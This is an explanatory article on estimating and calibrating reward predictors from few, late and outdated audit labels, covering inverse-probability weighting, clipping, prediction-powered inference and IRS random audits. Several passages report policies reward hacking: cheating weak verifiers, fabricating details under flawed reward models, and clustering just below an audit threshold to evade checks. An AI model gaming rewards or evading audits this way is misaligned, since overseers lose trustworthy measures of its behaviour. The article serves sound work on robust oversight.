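# Calibrating reward predictors with few, late and outdated audit labels

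## What the predictor estimates and what an audit records

A reward predictor is a learned model that estimates how a piece of work by an AI system will turn out, before anyone knows the result. Developers use such models in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever received higher rewards. They also use them to monitor systems already in service. A predictor's estimates are useful only if they agree with what happens later, and the most direct way to check this is to follow a small random sample of the work until its true results are known. Much of the statistics for this is old and comes from survey sampling. AI systems add a complication because the results can take months, and by then training has usually changed the system that produced the work.

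### Why the outcome cannot serve as the reward

An *episode* is one complete piece of work by an AI system, such as a finished task or a delivered plan. The *policy* is the version of the system that produces the episodes; training and new releases both change it. The *outcome*, written Y, is the long-run result of an episode, which becomes known only after a delay.

The delay alone makes it nearly impossible to reward each episode with its own outcome. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models for 600 steps, each of which used rewards from fresh attempts by the current policy. If every step had to wait 90 days for its rewards, such a run would take almost 150 years. Even when feedback comes quickly, collecting it on every interaction is usually impractical because reinforcement learning needs so many attempts (weeks of play for one Atari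 game), as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed training a model on the feedback that users do give and using that model to provide the rewards.

In a simulation from *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), a language model works as the buyer for a produce wholesaler over 90 simulated days, with up to 60 tool calls each morning. It receives a single grade after the last day, so one late outcome covers as many as 5,400 actions. Some consequences build up slowly. Customers who receive short deliveries order less over the following weeks, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls reduce their order volume by two-thirds. When the researchers trained a model on a quicker substitute, a daily score for restocking single items, the daily score rose but the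 90-day result fell.

Real software shows the same lag. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code contributions in 182 repositories after maintainers had accepted them. Code from AI agents needed about as much maintenance overall as human code, but more of that maintenance was repair, which could not have been known from acceptance alone. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, found that among lines that were modified, the median time to modification was about 40 days. They note that a modification is not necessarily a sign of a defect, since people also edit code to extend it.

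That caution applies to any audit, because someone has to decide what counts as the outcome. The same three researchers re-ran five published study designs on one dataset in a later paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), and found that a single measurement choice changed the result of each. An operator who defines the outcome after seeing the first labels can therefore get more or less the verdict they want, so the outcome has to be defined before then. In the example below, Y = 1 if the episode leads to a failure within 90 days, and Y = 0 otherwise.

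Because true outcomes arrive late, developers usually train on a substitute that is available sooner. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) describes how developers of systems meant to benefit their users train on dense signals such as engagement, because effects on well-being come late and are hard to observe at scale. A *predictor* is a more careful substitute. Developers fit it to past episodes with known outcomes, and it gives each new episode a *score*, f, as soon as the episode ends. When Y is 0 or 1, the score is an estimated probability of failure, and training rewards the policy for low scores. An *audit* follows one episode until somebody knows its true outcome.

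### One month of episodes

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 episodes in a month. A simple rule flags 10,000 of them as risky when they end, and the other 90,000 are routine. This month is the example throughout.

| | Routine | Flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| True failure rate | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Failures | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Score | 0.5% | 8% | 1.25% on average |
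| Audit probability | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% on average |
| Audits, about | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The *audit probability* is the chance that the operator audits a given episode, and it is fixed before the draw. Each audit takes 90 days. No real operator would know the true failure rates. The table includes them only so that readers can check a method's answer against the correct one.

### The record of an episode

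The operator keeps one line of data for every episode, audited or not. Here are three lines as they might look on 10 June if the operator has released a new policy on the first of each month since March.

| Features | Score | Policy version | Audit probability | Audited | Outcome | Date of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, 4 March | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5% | No | – | – |
| Routine, 20 April | 0.5% | 2 | 0.5% | Yes | – | – |
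| Flagged, 9 March | 8% | 1 | 5.5% | Yes | 1 | 7 June |

The predictor's features are whatever the operator knew when the episode ended, and it helps to record many of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends logging every attempt in full so that developers can use old runs to answer new questions. If outcomes take three months to arrive and a useful feature was not logged, developers must wait another three months for new data.

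The audit probability is still needed after the draw, to estimate results for the whole month from the audited episodes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use it to estimate how a change to the policy would alter its rate of cheating. They divide the contribution of each cheating response that an audit catches by that response's audit probability, which compensates for the cheating responses that were not audited. The estimate is unbiased if every response the verifier accepted had a positive chance of being audited and the audits make no systematic errors. The *audit weight* is one divided by the audit probability.

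The three lines also show the three ways an outcome can be missing or misleading. The episode of 4 March has no outcome because nobody audited it, and nobody will. The episode of 20 April is still under audit until its 90 days end on 19 July, and an operator who read the blank as a success would make the policy look safer than it is. The flagged episode of 9 March has a correct outcome, but it describes version 1, and version 4 is now in service. Such a *stale label* may be poor evidence about June, even though it is good evidence about March.

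Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, handle both missing and late labels with one observation mask, which marks whether each prediction's label is visible yet. They start from an earlier survey that distinguishes four settings by whether labels arrive immediately or late, and for all cases or only some. Its authors judged the combination of late and partial labels the least explored. Audits of long-run outcomes have this combination, and the policy also changes over time.

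### Bias, variance and calibration

The *residual* of an audited episode is its outcome minus its score, Y − f. For a flagged episode in the example this is 0.92 if the episode failed and −0.08 if it did not. Neither value shows that the score was wrong, since even a perfect forecast of 8% goes with eight failures in every hundred. The average is what carries information. With 11% of flagged episodes failing, their residuals average

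0.11 × 0.92 − 0.89 × 0.08 = 0.03,

so the score of 8% is three percentage points too low. For routine episodes the average residual is half a point.

*Bias* is a method's average answer over many repetitions minus the true value. If the operator averages the scores, the answer for the month is (90,000 × 0.5% + 10,000 × 8%) / 100,000 = 1.25%, and the bias is −0.75 points. More episodes would not reduce the bias, since a million episodes of the same mix would still give 1.25%.

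*Variance* measures how widely an estimate would scatter across repeated random draws. Suppose the operator ignored the predictor and audited 1,000 episodes, each with the same chance of selection. The share of failures among them would be an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but its standard error (the square root of the variance, and roughly the size of a typical miss) would be √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. A policy with a true rate of 2% could easily come out at 1.6% or 2.4%. The audits therefore avoid the bias in the scores, but give a noisier estimate. The average outcome equals the average score plus the average residual, here 1.25% + 0.75%, so the operator can compute a *corrected estimate* by taking the first term from all 100,000 scores and estimating only the second from audits.

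Variance can do damage in training even when there is no bias at all. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained language models with a cheap check that the models could cheat and a limited budget of stronger checks. In an arithmetic environment they tried a sparse random audit with a correction that makes the expected update equal to that of a full audit. Over three runs this ended 8.0 to 11.5 points below the researchers' own method in accuracy on new problems, whereas the full audit stayed within about two points of it. The two had the same target on average, and the sparse one paid for its noise. (The stronger check in these experiments returned its verdict at once, so delay played no part.)

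A predictor is *calibrated* when its scores agree with frequencies: of the episodes scored 10%, about 10% fail. In symbols, E[Y | f = s] = s for every score s that occurs. The predictor in the example is not calibrated, since 11% of the episodes scored 8% go on to fail. It does put flagged episodes above routine ones, which is the right order. People often take the one property for the other, so it is worth seeing them come apart. Take a different predictor and four groups of 1,000 episodes each:

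| Group | Score | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% |
| B | 20% | 2% |
| C | 30% | 5% |
| D | 40% | 12% |

The predictor ranks the groups in the correct order. The usual measure of ranking, AUC, is the chance that a randomly picked failure has a higher score than a randomly picked success, with ties counting half; here it is 0.74. But the scores add up to 1,000 expected failures, and only 200 happened. Replacing the four scores with 1%, 2%, 5% and 12% would make the predictor calibrated and leave the AUC at 0.74, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A predictor that scored all 4,000 episodes at 5% would also be calibrated, but it could not rank them. *Will It Survive?* reports an AUC of 0.78 for predicting, from a file's size and recent history, whether somebody will modify the agent's code in it. That figure does not show whether a file scored at 30% has a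 30% chance of such a change. A *calibration map* is a function, fitted on audited episodes, that turns raw scores into calibrated ones.

A reward model that ranks responses well can still give misleading scores. Wang and colleagues built two reward models that each picked the better of two responses 79.8% of the time, and trained policies against each. They measured true quality by the average of two stronger reward models. By that measure, 41% to 66% of the policies' gain in reward did not correspond to any improvement in quality. The two models also led to different failures. Policies trained against one invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, while policies trained against the other left 67% or 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, depending on the base model. These reward models do not output probabilities, so their errors are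 not miscalibration in the strict sense, and the measure of true quality also came from models. Still, the results are fairly direct evidence that ranking accuracy puts no useful limit on how far a score can mislead once a policy trains against it.

### How many labels each question needs

The number of audits needed depends on what the operator wants to know. Estimating a policy's average outcome takes comparatively few audits, because every label contributes to the same estimate. With a thousand random audits, the operator can estimate the average to within about 0.44 points, whether the month has 100,000 episodes or ten million.

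Calibrating the score for each kind of episode takes more labels, because each kind needs its own. The 450 routine audits in the example will turn up four or five failures. The standard error of the routine failure rate is then 0.47 points, nearly half the rate itself, which is too large to distinguish the true 1% from the predictor's 0.5%. The operator would need almost 1,600 routine audits for that gap to reach two standard errors. A real system might also have dozens of kinds of episode, rather than the two in this example.

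The number of audits needed to rank two policies depends on how far apart their failure rates are. If the other policy fails 6% of the time, about 190 random audits of each are enough for the difference to equal two standard errors. If it fails 1.5% of the time, about 5,500 audits of each are needed. The predictor's average scores would rank the policies correctly without any audits if its error were the same for both, but the results of Wang and colleagues give reason to doubt that it will be. In one of their runs, the share of the reward gain not matched by real improvement rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so the predictor's error was larger for the later policy, which a developer would be comparing with the earlier one.

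### Counterfactual oversight

In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, the plan of scoring everything and auditing an unpredictable few goes back to Paul Christiano, who called it counterfactual oversight. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital, he imagined an autonomous system that needs human judgment on its decisions but cannot wait for it. Each time, the system flips a heavily biased coin. With a small probability, 0.001% in his illustration, it consults a human. Whatever the coin shows, it acts at once on its prediction of what the human would say if asked, and the real answer may come long afterwards. (At 0.001%, the month of 100,000 episodes would yield a single audit.)

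In a companion essay, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, cases are drawn for labelling after the system has acted. Any case may be drawn, and the learner cannot tell which will be, so it cannot distinguish the labelled cases from the unlabelled ones. Christiano argued that if the learner does well on the labelled cases, it must also do well on the rest.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that Christiano co-wrote, describes a related proposal in terms of reinforcement learning. In *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. Learning from the labelled episodes alone would be very slow, so the agenda suggests training a model to predict the reward and using it on the unlabelled episodes, with some allowance for its uncertainty. As a first experiment, it proposes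 simple control tasks with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes, to see whether the system learns nearly as fast as when it sees the reward on every episode.

How unpredictable the draw must be seems to depend on the system being audited. Christiano thought his scheme was overkill for most purposes and doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographic random number generator. That seems right for a system that gains nothing from predicting the audit. It is less safe for a policy in training, which shifts towards whatever earns reward, including exploiting any pattern in what gets checked. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for long-lived personal agents, randomises its audits for this reason and treats a predictable audit as no better than none against an agent that games its rewards. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of the problem when they audited only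 responses above a fixed threshold of suspicion. There was a small excess of responses just below the threshold, which they call a first sign of evasion.

The guarantee covers only episodes that went into the same draw, and therefore came from the same period and the same policy. Where audit probabilities differ, it holds only among episodes with equal probabilities. In the example month, flagged episodes are 10% of all episodes but 55% of audits, so the thousand audited episodes do not represent the month until they are weighted. The labels must also be independent of the predictions. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a 2019 post by Wei Dai, states this condition explicitly, because a prediction that influences its own label can be self-fulfilling. For an audit, this means at least that whoever determines the outcome should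 not see the score.

The guarantee for March still holds despite the delay, because an outcome that arrives on 7 June belongs to a random sample of March's flagged episodes. The problem arises when the operator uses that outcome to judge June's episodes, which were not in the sample. Christiano describes a mild form of this problem, with a gap of one day, in *Synthesizing training data*, where he notes that an overseer has to supply labels frequently if the system is to respond quickly to changes. If the overseer labels cases each morning, every available label comes from an earlier day, and the system may behave differently on cases that are recognisably from today. Dai also lists the shift in the kinds of cases among the problems that random selection leaves open, because a predictor that never stops learning can eventually adjust to the shift but might perform very badly in the meantime.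 If it learns only from 90-day outcomes, that period lasts at least three months.

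## Weighting audited episodes by their chance of being audited

In the example month, the operator audits about 450 routine episodes and 550 flagged ones. At the true failure rates, 4.5 of the routine audits and 60.5 of the flagged ones end in a failure on average. With 65 failures in 1,000 audits, the plain average of the audited outcomes is 6.5%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. The error is systematic because a flagged episode is eleven times as likely as a routine one to be audited and also eleven times as likely to fail.

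### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

The remedy is to multiply each audited outcome by its audit weight, the number of episodes it represents. This weight is 200 for a routine episode and about 18 for a flagged one. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (Zhao, 2026) traces the idea to a 1943 paper by Hansen and Hurwitz and its general form to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

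Let A = 1 if the operator audits an episode and A = 0 otherwise, and let p be its audit probability. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of failures is

T = Σ A Y / p,

where the sum runs over all episodes in the month. Unaudited episodes contribute zero, so their outcomes are not needed. To see that the estimate is unbiased, treat the outcomes as fixed numbers, so that only the draw is random. The expected value of A is p, and therefore

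E[T] = Σ E[A] Y / p
= Σ p Y / p = Σ Y.

In the example, the average audit gives 4.5/0.005 + 60.5/0.055 = 900 + 1,100 = 2,000 failures, which is the correct number. The proof holds regardless of why episodes fail or how good the predictor is. The draws don't need to be independent, as long as each episode's probability of being audited is correct.

The estimate for a single month can still differ noticeably from the true rate. Each routine failure that the audits find adds 200 to the total, or 0.2 percentage points to the rate. With flagged failures at their expected count of 60.5, finding two routine failures would give an estimate of 1.5%, and finding seven would give 2.5%. If the operator draws each episode independently, the variance of T is the sum of (1 − p)/p over the episodes that fail. This is 198,000, which gives a standard error of 445 failures, or 0.445 percentage points. Routine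 failures account for 90% of the variance. Auditing every episode with the same 1% probability would give the same variance (2,000 × 99), so these particular probabilities don't make the estimate of the overall rate more precise, although they do yield many more labels on flagged episodes. A later section derives better probabilities.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

With independent draws, the number of audits varies from month to month. Suppose that 480 routine episodes come up instead of 450, along with 550 flagged ones. The weights then add up to 106,000, although the month has only 100,000 episodes. The Hájek or self-normalised estimator corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the known number of episodes:

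(Σ A Y / p) / (Σ A / p).

If 5 of those routine episodes and 60 of the flagged ones fail, the weighted number of failures is 2,091. Horvitz–Thompson then gives a failure rate of 2.09% and Hájek gives 1.97%, which are close. If the operator counted successes instead, Horvitz–Thompson would give a success rate of 103.9% and Hájek would give 98.03%. *Adjusting auxiliary variables under approximate neighborhood interference* (2024) notes that adding a constant to every outcome shifts the Hájek estimate by exactly that constant. It therefore makes no difference to the Hájek estimate whether the operator counts failures or successes, but Horvitz–Thompson lacks this property.

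Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, give one large-sample variance formula that covers both estimators. For a month of N episodes with mean outcome μ, it is

Σ [(1 − p)/p] (Y − λμ)² / N²,

with λ = 0 for Horvitz–Thompson and λ = 1 for Hájek. For the failure rate in the example, the standard errors are 0.445 and 0.444 points. For the success rate they are 4.23 and 0.444.

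The Hájek estimator's stability comes with a small bias, because its denominator is random too. In *Worth Weighting?*, Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) scale each weight by the average audit probability and approximate the bias as minus the covariance between outcomes and weights, divided by the expected number of audits. In the example this is 0.0016 points, less than 0.5% of the standard error. The bias can matter if there are few audits and the rarely audited episodes have extreme outcomes.

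By the variance formula, Horvitz–Thompson has lower variance than Hájek only if the mean outcome, with each episode weighted by (1 − p)/p, is less than half the overall mean. In the example, the weighted mean is 1.1% and half the overall mean is 1%, so the two variances are nearly equal. If the operator could flag risky episodes more accurately, Horvitz–Thompson would be slightly better for counting failures. For outcomes far from zero, such as a satisfaction rating between 1 and 5, Hájek usually has much lower variance.

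The Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimates can differ greatly when one unit has an extreme weight. Khan and Ugander imagine ten units that all have an outcome of 1. Nine have a selection probability of 1/2, and the tenth has a selection probability of 1/100,000. If the sample contains only four of the nine, Horvitz–Thompson estimates the mean at 0.8. If it also contains the tenth, the estimate jumps to about 10,000. Hájek gives 1 in both cases.

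An operator can also avoid choosing between the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators by drawing exactly 450 routine and 550 flagged episodes. The weights then always sum to 100,000 and the two estimators agree. Zhao describes Hájek as one of several methods that cancel part of the randomness in Horvitz–Thompson. The next section covers another, which uses the predictor's scores.

### What the draw has to satisfy

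The weights are correct only if they match how episodes came to have known outcomes. Every episode needs a positive audit probability, and the operator must record that probability before the draw. Among episodes with the same record, those that will fail must be as likely to be audited as those that will succeed. The draw may depend on the score or the flag, since both are in the record.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, state similar conditions for the *selective labels* problem, where past decisions determine whose outcomes are known. A lender, for instance, learns about repayment only from the borrowers it approved. Ulichney and Coston note that data can partly test whether every kind of case had a positive chance of selection, but cannot directly test whether selection was independent of the outcome. A random audit guarantees this independence by design,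 provided that a random number generator whose only input is the record chooses the episodes and nobody interferes with the resulting list.

**Groups never audited.** Suppose the operator audits only flagged episodes. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is then 1,100 failures in 100,000 episodes, or 1.1%, which would be correct only if no routine episode failed. The Hájek estimate is 11%, which would be correct only if routine episodes failed as often as flagged ones. The audits contain no information about routine episodes, so no choice of weights can recover the true rate of 2%. The operator can either report a rate for flagged episodes alone or make an assumption about the routine ones.

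**Audits after complaints.** Suppose staff add 20 routine episodes to the month's audits because users complained about them, and all 20 are failures. If these episodes get the usual routine weight of 200, they add 4,000 failures and raise the estimated failure rate from 2% to 6%. Auditors who choose cases by hand, or swap an awkward case for an easier one, cause the same kind of error, but its direction is harder to predict. The operator can investigate complaints without causing this error by committing in advance to audit every episode that draws one. Those episodes then have an audit probability of 1 and a weight of 1, and the operator uses the random sample to estimate failures only among episodes without complaints.

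**Audits that cannot be completed.** A customer may have left, or the logs may be gone. If the chance of completion depends only on recorded features, Miratrix and colleagues multiply it by the chance of being audited. With 80% of routine audits completed, for example, the chance of a known outcome is 0.5% × 0.8 = 0.4%, and the weight becomes 250. But completion may depend on the outcome. If auditors can complete every audit of a success but only 70% of audits of failures, because dissatisfied customers stop answering, the weighted estimate falls to 1.4%, and the operator cannot detect the error from the record. The operator can still calculate how much the missing outcomes could change the estimate. If 45 routine audits remain incomplete, they represent 9,000 episodes, so counting them all as failures instead of successes would raise the estimate by nine points. Extra money is probably better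 spent on completing the audits already drawn than on drawing new ones.

Operators who did not log the audit probabilities may try to estimate them from past selections. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested this in a related problem, where past decisions with known probabilities are used to evaluate a different decision rule. With the true probabilities, weighting alone had a bias of more than 10% in 6.3% of test cases. With estimated probabilities, that share rose to between 37% and 63%, depending on the model used to estimate them. Li notes that this was a hard case because the simulated selection rule was difficult to recover. Using estimated probabilities hardly affected methods that also used a prediction of the outcome.

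If the selection program still exists, the operator can run it again and count how often it picks each episode. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) analyses this approach for recommendation systems and chatbots, which rarely log how likely they were to display what they did. The observed frequency is an unbiased estimate of the probability, but one divided by the frequency overestimates the weight on average. For an audit probability of 0.5% and 1,000 runs, their approximation puts the excess at about 20%. Their solution is to keep running the program until it has made the original choice r more times. If this takes K runs, K/r is an unbiased estimate of the weight. For the month's audits, this method would multiply the variance by 1 + 1/r and, with r = 5, require about 1,000 runs for each routine audit. It also requires the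 same version of the program with the same settings, which the operator often can't reproduce.

### Clipping large weights

A few large weights cause most of the variance, so analysts often *clip* them, replacing every weight above some limit with the limit itself. Clipping reduces the variance but biases the estimate, because the clipped episodes no longer represent their full share of the month's episodes. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) bounds this bias, and the bound grows with the amount of weight cut off. When the outcome is failure, clipping the Horvitz–Thompson weights always biases the estimated failure rate downward, which makes a policy look safer than it is.

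The table below gives the effects of two limits for the example month, in percentage points. The last column measures total error as the square root of the squared bias plus the variance.

| Largest weight | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (no clipping) | 2.000% | 0 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| 150 | 1.775% | −0.225 | 0.346 | 0.413 |
| 100 | 1.550% | −0.450 | 0.252 | 0.516 |

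A limit of 150 helps slightly and a limit of 100 hurts, but the operator could not tell whether a given limit would help or hurt without knowing the true failure rates. The effect of clipping also varied in Li's benchmark. It did nothing when the design already kept weights at 50 or below, but reduced the median relative error from 0.111 to 0.090 when weights could reach 200.

With more data, a fixed limit compares worse with not clipping, because the bias it causes does not shrink. With ten times as many episodes and the same audit probabilities, the total error would be 0.14 points without clipping and 0.25 with a limit of 150, nearly all of it bias. *Trimming*, which leaves out units with extreme probabilities, has the same problem. *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?* (2025) reports a simulation that trimmed units with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. As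 the sample grew from 1,000 to 100,000, the bias stayed close to −0.1 while the standard deviation fell from 0.082 to 0.009, so the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value dropped from 66% to zero. Trimming is defensible if the analyst says that the answer now concerns a smaller population, which is how Athey and colleagues treat it.

Leaving extreme weights alone is also risky. *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect* (2026) found in simulations that the usual standard errors tend to be too small when weights are extreme. In the example month, for instance, the audits have about a one in sixteen chance of finding at most one routine failure. If they find exactly one, and the usual number of flagged failures, the estimate is 1.3% and the calculated standard error is only 0.24 points, so an interval of two standard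 errors either side misses the true 2%. The estimate and its standard error are both too low because they depend on the same few failures.

Preventing large weights is usually better than clipping them. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) mixes the intended audit probabilities (70%) with a uniform one (30%) before the draw. In the example, this would raise the routine probability from 0.5% to 0.65% and lower the flagged one from 5.5% to 4.15%, without changing the expected number of audits. The largest weight would fall from 200 to 154. The estimate stays unbiased because the operator records the mixed probabilities and weights each audited episode by the inverse of its own.

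### Random and risk-based tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has for years run research audits alongside operational audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the agency on data from 2006 to 2014. The research audits cover a stratified random sample of around 15,000 returns a year. The agency divides taxpayers into classes by income and claimed credits, samples the classes at different rates, and examines each selected return almost line by line. The operational audits are meant to collect unpaid tax, so the agency is more likely to select returns whose risk score suggests they need a large correction.

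Weighting makes a large difference even within the random sample. In 2006 the 13,403 research audits found an average of $2,258 in misreported tax per return. Weighted to represent all 133 million returns, the average was $964. The national total would be about $300 billion using the unweighted average and $128 billion using the weighted one, before the adjustments the agency makes for misreporting that audits miss. The unweighted average would also have exaggerated the growth in misreporting. By 2014 it had risen by 123%, to $5,024, while the weighted average had risen by 26%, to $1,218. One reason is that returns with incomes of at least $1 million went from 5% of the audits to 11%.

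The IRS did not use operational audits to estimate total misreporting. Averaging their results would repeat the error of the 6.5% figure on a larger scale, because the risk score is used to select returns likely to contain misreporting. Weighting could correct for that only if each return had a known, positive chance of selection. Weighting also could not correct for the difference in what the audits measure, since operational audits concentrate on specific issues and a full examination does not.

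Henderson and colleagues asked whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, predicts the correction for each return and always audits the returns with the highest predictions, giving them a weight of 1. It sorts the remaining returns into bins by predicted correction, picks bins at random with a preference for high ones, and then picks returns within a bin with equal probability. Every return's audit probability is therefore known, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is unbiased. Simpler designs can lose this property. When the researchers estimated another method's selection probabilities on a different dataset by simulating it 1,000 times at each step, about 75% of the estimates were zero.

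The method was tested in a simulation that treated the past research audits as the whole population. Each year a method could select 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it received the results a year later. The errors in the table are percentages of the true average.

| Selection and estimate | Tax found over nine years | Bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random, weighted | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 13.1% |
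| Highest predictions, model's estimate | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 21.5% |
| 90% highest predictions and 10% random, model's estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 10.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, weighted | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 26.8% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random selection and had almost no bias, but its total error was the largest of the four. In this version, 480 of the 600 audits went to the highest predictions, so the other 120 had to represent everyone else. A biased method that estimated the average from a model's predictions had the smallest total error. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that their bias will stay small. They also note that their own method does not use earlier years when it estimates the average, and suggest that a model's predictions might help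 reduce its variance.

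## Combining scores with audited outcomes

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate does not use the predictor's scores, although all 100,000 episodes in the month have one. The corrected estimate starts from the total of those scores, 1,250 predicted failures, and uses the audits only to estimate the error in that total.

### The corrected estimate

Add up the scores of all episodes, then add the weighted residuals of the audited ones:

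C = Σ f + Σ A (Y − f) / p.

Dividing by the number of episodes turns this into a rate, the average score plus the weighted average residual. In the example month, an average draw gives these figures:

| | Routine | Flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 450 | 800 | 1,250 |
| Failures that the audits find | 4.5 | 60.5 | 65 |
| Failures that the scores predict among the audits | 2.25 | 44 | 46.25 |
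| Shortfall times audit weight | 450 | 300 | 750 |
| Corrected estimate | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

The proof that this is unbiased is the one for Horvitz–Thompson, with the scores treated as fixed numbers as well as the outcomes:

E[C] = Σ f + Σ E[A] (Y − f) / p
= Σ f + Σ (Y − f) = Σ Y.

The scores cancel, so a predictor that scored every episode at 90%, or picked its scores at random, would give the same answer on average. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) gives the same result for surveys with unequal sampling weights, provided the prediction method does not depend on the sample. A similar condition applies here because the proof treats f as a fixed number, which is wrong if developers fitted the predictor on the same audits now used to correct it.

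The proof also depends on correct audit probabilities, but the corrected estimate is less sensitive to errors in them than weighting alone. Suppose every episode's real chance of an audit was a fifth lower than the recorded one. Horvitz–Thompson would then give 1,600 failures on average, and the corrected estimate would give 1,250 + 0.8 × 750 = 1,850, because the error affects only the residuals. With a perfectly calibrated predictor, the residuals would average zero and the error would not bias the estimate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls this property double robustness, which means that with enough data, the estimate approaches the truth if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. Double robustness probably explains why, in Li's benchmark, using estimated probabilities hardly affected the methods that also used a prediction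 of the outcome.

This protection does not hold when the chance of completing an audit depends on the outcome. In the earlier example, where auditors complete only 70% of audits of failures, the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 1.43%, hardly better than weighting alone. Song and colleagues found the same problem in housing data, where every method they tried was biased when the chance of observing a price depended on the price itself.

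### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have derived this formula in several ways. In survey sampling it is called the *difference estimator*. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces it to a 1976 paper by Cassel and colleagues. Survey statisticians often have some information on everyone in a population, from a census or tax records, but have the answers they want from only a few people. They predict everyone's answer and use the sampled answers to correct the predicted total.

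In 1994 Robins and colleagues derived a more general version while working on missing data. It is called *augmented inverse-probability weighting* (AIPW) because it augments a Horvitz–Thompson estimate with predictions. In 2023 Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) for machine-learning predictors, which the analyst can use without understanding how they work. Its basic form assumes that every case has the same chance of being labeled, so the correction is the plain average of the residuals. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes a weighted version for surveys in which that chance varies, as it does in the example month.

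A second paper from 2023 added a *tuning factor*, λ, which controls how much the scores count:

λ Σ f + Σ A (Y − λf) / p.

This is the corrected estimate when λ = 1 and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate when λ = 0. It is unbiased for any λ chosen before the draw. Tuning λ gives the method called PPI++, and Mozer shows that it also has a forerunner in survey sampling, the generalised regression estimator, where λ is a regression coefficient. "Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference, by van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), places PPI and PPI++ within AIPW. According to Mozer, PPI added an extension to quantities other than averages and easy-to-use software.

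The two traditions differ in what they estimate. A survey statistician estimates the number of failures in this month. PPI treats the month as a sample of what the policy could have produced and estimates the underlying failure rate, which adds the month's random variation to the uncertainty. In the example this raises the standard error from 441 failures to about 443, so an operator with few audits can ignore the distinction.

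### The size of the residuals

If the operator draws each episode independently, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(C) = Σ [(1 − p)/p] (Y − f)².

This is the Horvitz–Thompson variance with the residual in place of the outcome. A good predictor makes the estimate precise because it leaves small residuals. Bias in the scores cancels out of the estimate on average, but it still makes the residuals larger.

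For the example month, the formula gives a standard error of 441 failures, against 445 without the scores, so the 100,000 predictions reduce it by only about 1%. The reduction is small because every routine episode has a score of 0.5%, which means that one that fails has a residual of 0.995 instead of 1. Better calibration would barely help, since the standard error would still round to 441 with scores of exactly 1% and 11%.

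Because each score is constant within its group, it cannot distinguish the episodes that fail from those that don't. The scores improve the estimate only slightly, by correcting for chance variation in how many episodes are audited from each group. When 480 routine episodes are drawn instead of 450, Horvitz–Thompson overcounts routine failures, and the scores offset this because they also predict more failures among 480 audits. If the operator draws exactly 450 routine and 550 flagged episodes, the scores cancel, and the corrected estimate equals the Horvitz–Thompson estimate whatever the two scores are.

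With a calibrated predictor that explains half the variance of the outcomes within each group, the standard error falls to 312 failures, about what the operator would get from twice as many audits. But the predictor would have to be very good. For example, it could narrow the 90,000 routine episodes to about 1,800 that contain all 900 routine failures, and the flagged episodes to about 2,000 that contain all 1,100 flagged failures.

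The recorded features also limit what any predictor can do. In *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, Lee and Kim (2026) prove for random samples with equal probabilities that the ideal score is the true average outcome given the recorded features. No well-behaved estimator has a lower variance in large samples than the one that uses this score. If the operator's record contained only the flag, 441 would be about the best achievable with these audit probabilities, even with a better model. Improving on it would require features that separate failing episodes from similar successful ones.

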